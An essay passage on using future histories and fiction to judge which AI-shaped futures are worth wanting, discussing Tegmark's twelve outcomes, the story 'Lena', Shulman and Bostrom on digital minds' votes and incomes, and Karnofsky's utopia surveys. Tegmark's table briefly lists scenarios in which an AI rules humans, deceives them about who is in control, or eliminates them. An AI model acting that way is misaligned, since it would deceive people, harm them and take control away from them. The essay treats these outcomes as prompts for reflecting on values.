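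Another reason is that later generations, or AIs that people trust, should know far more than anyone does now. Present plans for the galaxies will be worthless if superintelligence goes badly, and better planners will be available if it goes well. But MacAskill and Moorhouse count digital minds and the governance of space among the challenges that rapid progress in AI will bring, and argue that people cannot always leave such challenges to future AI.

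Some decisions are hard to reverse. Suppose a group launches a ship at half the speed of light, and fifty years later other people decide it should have carried a nightwatchman. The ship is already 25 light-years away. A second ship at 60 per cent of light speed would need another 250 years to catch it, and both would then be 150 light-years from Earth. A radio message would arrive sooner, but the crew could ignore it. A rule requiring a nightwatchman therefore has to be made before the first launch, even though its effects would last for millions of years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends working now on decisions about space and about what rights, if any, AIs should have.

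Beliefs about the distant future can also change what people do today. If investors expect wealth at the moment of AGI to determine who owns the galaxies for ever, they have a reason to take wild risks and to oppose any safety rule that might delay their profits. The LessWrong post on the epilogue says this has already begun, citing jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass", and notes that the *AI 2040* team saw the same danger. A government might reduce the rush by announcing early that it would not recognise claims to own galaxies, whether or not anyone ever reached one.

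A government could do this without planning for the year 12,000. It could list the decisions it expects to face in the next twenty years, pick out those that would be hard to undo, and ask people to write several different histories of what each might lead to. Most decisions on the list would be ordinary, but a law on who owns a copied mind, or a licence for the first ship to another star, would need a longer story than any in the British government's set.

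## Can these stories show which futures are worth wanting?

A government that writes a law on copied minds has to decide what the law is for, and no forecast can settle that. Fiction may help, because readers can learn something about their own values from a story even if nothing in it ever happens. Someone may agree in principle that people should be free to copy themselves, then read about a woman whose copy wants to see their children at weekends, and discover an objection they had never considered.

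Philosophers use thought experiments in the same way, but usually leave out everything except the point at issue. A future history also includes work, families, courts and boredom, so it can raise problems its author was not looking for.

### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark wanted readers to choose a future as well as predict one. In a chapter on the next 10,000 years, his book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible outcomes of developing superintelligence or failing to. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence. The table groups them by who is in control.

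| In control | Outcome | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|
| No single ruler | Libertarian utopia | They live beside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences, and property rights keep the peace |
| No single ruler | Egalitarian utopia | They live beside cyborgs and uploads, with no private property and a guaranteed income |
| An AI | Benevolent dictator | They live under strict rules, which most of them think are good |
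| An AI | Protector god | They feel in charge of their lives, and many doubt that the AI exists |
| An AI | Gatekeeper | The AI mostly leaves them alone but stops anyone from building another superintelligence |
| An AI | Zookeeper | Some survive, feel like zoo animals and hate it |
| An AI | Descendants | They die out, but see the AIs as worthy children |
| An AI | Conquerors | The AI gets rid of them |
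| Humans | Enslaved god | They use a captive superintelligence, for good or ill |
| Humans | 1984 | They live in a surveillance state that bans some AI research |
| Humans | Reversion | They give up modern technology and live much like the Amish |
| Nobody | Self-destruction | They wipe themselves out before anyone builds a superintelligence |

Humans survive in nine of the twelve outcomes, but survival does not settle which are better. A reader could reasonably prefer "Descendants", in which humanity ends, to "Zookeeper", in which it continues in misery. One-sentence summaries also include some judgment of the outcomes they describe. Conn, for example, writes that the AIs in "Descendants" give humanity "a graceful exit". Before agreeing, a reader might want to know whether anyone asked for more children and was refused, and what life was like for the youngest person alive.

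"Protector god" raises a different difficulty. Its people are happy partly because they are wrong about who runs the world. Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 possible futures by how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results. To place "Protector god" on such a map, someone would first have to decide whether happy people are really well off if they have been deceived about something so important. A story in which one of them finds out would help readers decide.

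Tegmark wrote short fiction for many of the outcomes. According to SuperSummary's study guide, he never reveals which one he prefers. He invited readers to vote instead. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 participants, who chose among the twelve outcomes and answered broader questions, such as whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and whether life should spread into space.

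People chose to take a survey linked to a book about AI, so the sample was not random, and adding more such people would not remove the bias. The margin of error of about 0.8 points for a random sample of that size therefore does not apply. The results can show what Tegmark's audience liked, but not what humanity wants. Many respondents may also have known the outcomes only from the short summaries. Someone who votes for "Libertarian utopia" because of the words "coexist peacefully" has not yet thought about what happens to a person with no property.

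### "Lena"

The short story "Lena" (2021) shows how much a summary can hide. Sam Hughes, under the pen name qntm, wrote it as an encyclopaedia article from the future about MMAcevedo, a computer file containing the first brain scan that can be run as a working mind. The file is a copy of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate scanned in 2031. Others later share it without his permission. American courts rule that he has no right to control it, and it becomes a standard tool for research and industry.

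Whenever somebody starts the file, Acevedo wakes up believing the scan has just happened. He is proud and excited, so he cooperates, and companies value him for it. They use him for tasks such as driving vehicles or operating warehouse machines. When he wears out, they start again from the file. The article describes all this in the tone of a product manual. Together, the copies have lived more than 150 billion years. The original Acevedo came to think the scan was the greatest mistake of his life and wanted every copy deleted.

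Scott Alexander's em surgeon, whom the hospital keeps restarting from a rested copy, works under nearly the same arrangement as Acevedo. A reader who found the surgeon ingenious as economics but is horrified by Acevedo has to explain the difference. Perhaps the surgeon agreed to be copied, knew what would happen, and could expect the original to benefit. In that case the reader objects to the lack of consent, not to copying and deletion themselves. If the surgeon now seems horrifying too, the reader has a reason to reject much of Hanson's em economy, even if the economics is right.

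Hughes later published a post explaining that "Lena" isn't about uploading. Readers discussed it on the forum MetaFilter in the thread *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), where one admitted missing the point and was grateful for the explanation. In the Hacker News thread *Lena by qntm (2021)*, another reader called the story a parable about slavery and labour rights, in which phrases such as "relatively docile" hide the worst kinds of torture. The title appears to refer to Lena Forsén. Engineers used her photograph from *Playboy* for decades to test image-processing software without her agreement, and she later asked them to stop.

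A story about present-day workers can still expose a gap in a future law. "Lena" is also a reason to read the far-future timelines more carefully, because many of them are written in the same style. The Orion's Arm encyclopaedia describes its first uploads, which failed within seconds, mainly as a stage in the technology's development, but a reader who comes to it from "Lena" will wonder what those seconds were like for them.

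### Votes and incomes for copied minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, worry about the opposite danger, that people might ruin themselves by treating digital minds fairly. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a being far better than any human at turning resources into wellbeing. Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries by, for example, needing few resources to run, thinking thousands of times faster than people, enjoying much stronger pleasures, or wanting things that are very easy to provide. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. In a shortage, that is a strong argument for giving the energy to the digital minds.

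The argument doesn't depend on the utilitarian view that people should always do whatever produces the most wellbeing, because ordinary principles such as equal treatment, majority rule and the freedom to have children lead to similar trouble. People can follow all of these principles at once today because raising a new voter takes about two decades.

Suppose a country of 10 million people pays everyone an equal basic income from a fund of 100 billion a year, so each person receives 10,000. If a billion digital minds become citizens with the same rights, the payment drops to about 99. A digital mind might live well on that, but a human would starve. To prevent that, the country would have to pay humans more than other citizens with equal moral claims, or restrict how fast digital citizens reproduce.

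Elections have the same weakness. Suppose a country has 10 million human voters, and 5.2 million prefer Ada while 4.8 million prefer Ben. One of Ben's rich supporters makes a million copies of herself, and each copy gets a vote. Ben now wins by 5.8 million to 5.2 million. If running a copy costs 10,000 a year, as it did for the upload lawyers, running a million of them on election day costs about 27 million. If she then switched them all off, she would have caused a million deaths as well as stealing the election. In the next election Ada's supporters would do the same, and soon the votes of people who could not afford copies would hardly matter.

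Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever makes copies might have to share their own vote with them. The rich supporter and her million copies would then have one vote between them, and Ada would win. They argue that the rule need not discriminate against digital minds, since humans would probably adopt it for themselves too if they could duplicate themselves. Similarly, if anyone could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments might give out a limited number of permits, or require parents to put up enough money to support each child before making it.

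"Lena" shows a problem with making copies share a vote. Other people made most of Acevedo's copies, so if all of them had to share his vote, strangers could take nearly all of it without his consent. If copies instead shared the vote of whoever made them, those made by a company would have no vote, because companies don't have one. Even a copy that was made fairly may live for another forty years, form its own opinions and still have only a millionth of a vote. A better law might delay a copy's right to vote until it has lived independently for some years, and limit how many copies anyone can make.

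Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing would lose almost nothing by accepting this. Humans would still be enormously rich, since 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output is about two billion times the energy they use now. The bargain would be hard to maintain once humans are a tiny minority. One possible solution is to create digital minds that want to uphold it.

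They consider whether it would be wrong to design minds that consent to human privileges, since many people would object to engineering a child's genes to make it respect its parents' property. But parents can leave a child's natural dispositions alone, while a programmer has to give a digital mind some set of preferences. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Acevedo's cheerful cooperation depends on his not knowing what has happened to him, which shows why willingness alone isn't enough. A mind that supported the bargain after learning all the facts would be a much better case.

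Two responses have questioned the framework. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse a single being that benefits more than a human with a large group that outweighs humans by its numbers. The distinction matters because a limit on copying deals only with the group. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* calls some of their later proposals too conservative and too human-centred, like an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings it does not fit. For instance, it is unclear how many votes to give a mind that merges with others every evening and splits up in the morning.

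### Why described utopias put people off

"Lena" is a warning, and readers can easily see what is wrong with its world. A world that readers would want to live in is much harder to describe. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports that he collected utopias from existing books, wrote some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them. None reached an average of 4 out of 5.

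Karnofsky gives three reasons why descriptions of utopia sound unappealing. They sound dull because they lack conflict, which people need for humour, friendship and a sense of achievement. They sound homogeneous because a writer describing daily life has to pick some way of living, and any one way suits only a few people. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that no writer thinks to include. His example is the novel *Walden Two*, whose inhabitants work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. Although each sentence in a summary of the novel describes an improvement, he pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

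Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports that single features scored much higher than whole societies in the same survey. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each scored at least 4.5. Added detail therefore seems to make a good future less attractive, whereas in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments it made a future seem more likely. If both effects are general, a detailed story about a good future may leave readers too confident that it could happen and too reluctant to want it.

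In the best-scoring society, people had wealth and the freedom to do whatever they liked, but the description left out how they lived. Karnofsky was surprised, because most of his respondents were on the political left, and a utopia he had built around government did very badly. But a society described only as free is hard to picture and so not very inspiring.

Karnofsky gets around this by offering several worlds. In one, everything is as it is now except that problems such as disease, hunger and violence have gone. In another, everyone feels constant pleasure. Between these are a world where people compete to make art, games and scientific discoveries, with the usual jealousy and disappointment, and another where the same people are much calmer about failure. Finally, he imagines a waiting room with a door to each of these worlds. People can try one for decades, come back and choose another,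 or design a new one. Karnofsky likes this arrangement better than any of the worlds behind the doors, though it depends heavily on people being digital. He doesn't explain who runs the waiting room, or what stops that person from locking it.

### Philosophers who write fiction

Some philosophers have tried to describe good futures through stories. Bostrom wrote *Deep Utopia* (2024) largely as fiction. In it, a version of Bostrom lectures for a week on a world where technology has solved every practical problem, and a few students attend and argue. Losing paid work is the easier problem, since people could garden or raise their children instead. But if a pill keeps people fitter than gardening does, and a machine is better at raising children, many of these activities lose their point too.

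Bostrom answers in part that some purposes need a person's own effort. A helicopter is no use to someone who wants to climb a mountain, and a man who has promised to tend his grandfather's grave himself can't send a robot. The fictional setting suits this material because the students can remain unconvinced. In one story within the book, a rich man leaves his fortune to a space heater. His trustees have to work out what could benefit a heater, and end up giving it a mind. The story makes the question of what it takes for something to have interests funny and hard to avoid, when a treatise might have made it dry.

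Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Baum on describing civilisation's long-run trajectories, begins his short story "The Adventure" with an old man dying in pain before his daughter can reach him. The man then wakes up in a far better world. This opening makes an alien future easier to relate to, because the man is as lost as the reader and has an obvious reason to be glad. Armstrong warns that the story covers only a tiny part of its utopia. That is a fair answer to the charge that the utopia is homogeneous, but readers have to take the other parts on trust.

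MacAskill published a short story alongside *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book arguing that people should give much more weight to the interests of future generations. He recommends keeping many options open and letting different societies experiment until people better understand what is valuable. A short story can hardly depict this, because it has to show one particular life. Ngo made "The Gentle Romance" less dull by building it around a marriage.

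### Whose futures are these?

Bostrom, Shulman, Armstrong, MacAskill and Sandberg all worked at or with research institutes in Oxford. A reader who learns about good futures mainly from them gets the views of a very small group.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much more serious charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that the goal of building AGI comes largely from a set of ideologies rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven of these, including transhumanism (the use of technology to enhance people), effective altruism and longtermism. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes survive in the AGI movement, and that its products harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also say that its members talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity"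 to avoid answering for this. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

The historical link between transhumanism and eugenics is partly right. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Some of the imagined futures can also be compared to eugenics. Hanson expects most em workers to be copies of about 1,000 very productive people. He does not recommend this, but a disabled reader may notice sooner than an economist how many kinds of people are missing from that future.

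In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan replies that Torres treats people who discuss the same ideas as if they held the same beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that any delay will cause deaths. Both think AI will matter enormously, but they disagree about nearly everything that follows from that. Brennan also points out that concern for people who don't exist yet is normal, since much of the case for limiting climate change rests on it.

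Brennan concludes that the two sides really disagree about what a utopia should look like. Torres has called for humility, attunement to nature and an end to technological innovation, but has given few details. Brennan wonders what would happen to premature babies in that world, since they need machines to survive. Torres could answer with a story, and the test would be as fair to Torres as it is to Hanson. Brennan concedes that the discussion needs more people "who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

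Where an idea came from does not show whether it is true or good, so the link with eugenics is a reason to examine these futures closely rather than dismiss them all. The narrowness of the group is a bigger problem, because readers who use stories to discover what they value can only react to the futures somebody has written. It does little harm to calculations about the speed of light, which come out the same whoever does them.

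These timelines may be missing other ways of thinking about time. According to an essay in the magazine Strange Horizons, many Indigenous cultures do not think of time as a straight line. In Shona culture, in southern Africa, *ngozi* is an avenging spirit that can trouble a murderer's family for generations. The Akan people of Ghana have the idea of *sankofa*, going back to fetch what is needed from the past. A timeline of dated entries makes it easy to move on from a crime once the next era begins. A writer who took *ngozi* seriously might have the descendants of Orion's Arm's upload companies answer, three centuries later, for the minds that died in 2370.

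### How much does a reader's reaction prove?

Readers can react to the same future in opposite ways. Charles Stross meant *Accelerando* as a warning, but he wrote in a comment on the MetaFilter thread about "Lena" that people send him fan mail for it because they think it describes a utopia. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommends "Chaser 6", Alicorn's story about digital people, and expects it to sound like a utopia to some readers and a dystopia to others.

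Some of this is real disagreement about what matters, but some of it comes from how the author tells the story. Plots need conflict, so novelists show the worst parts of good societies. Banks set most of the Culture novels where the Culture meets its enemies. A reader could finish them with a vivid sense of the Culture's wars and hardly any sense of the trillions of people living pleasant lives. The need for conflict can also make a terrible world attractive, because an interstellar war is exciting to read about and readers tend to imagine themselves as survivors.

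The choice of character can matter even more. Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a joyful city and then reveals that its happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Without the child, readers would have approved of the city, and a story about the child alone would not have shown them what the others stood to lose. An author could similarly retell "Lena" from the point of view of a patient saved by one of Acevedo's copies. Stories also convey scale poorly, since a reader feels about as much for one copy of Acevedo as for a million.

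Small changes in wording have similar effects outside fiction. *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post comparing studies of whether people want longer lives, finds that more people say yes when the question guarantees good health. Unfamiliarity distorts judgement as well. Karnofsky suspects that an accurate description of today's world would have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago.

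In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a check for this called the reversal test. If someone thinks it would be bad for people to live to 300, but also bad for them to die at 40, they have to explain why the present lifespan happens to be about right. They may have a good explanation, or they may just prefer what they are used to.

A reaction to a story is therefore weak evidence that a whole future is good or bad, but better evidence that the reader cares about something an abstract plan left out. The reader can find out what that is by changing the story one detail at a time. Suppose Acevedo's copies had all volunteered, knew the date, and could stop whenever they liked. If the story no longer seems horrifying, the reader objected to the deception and the force. If it still seems horrifying, the reader may think that nobody should erase a mind's memories and restart it,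 even with its permission, in which case a law that required only consent would not be enough.
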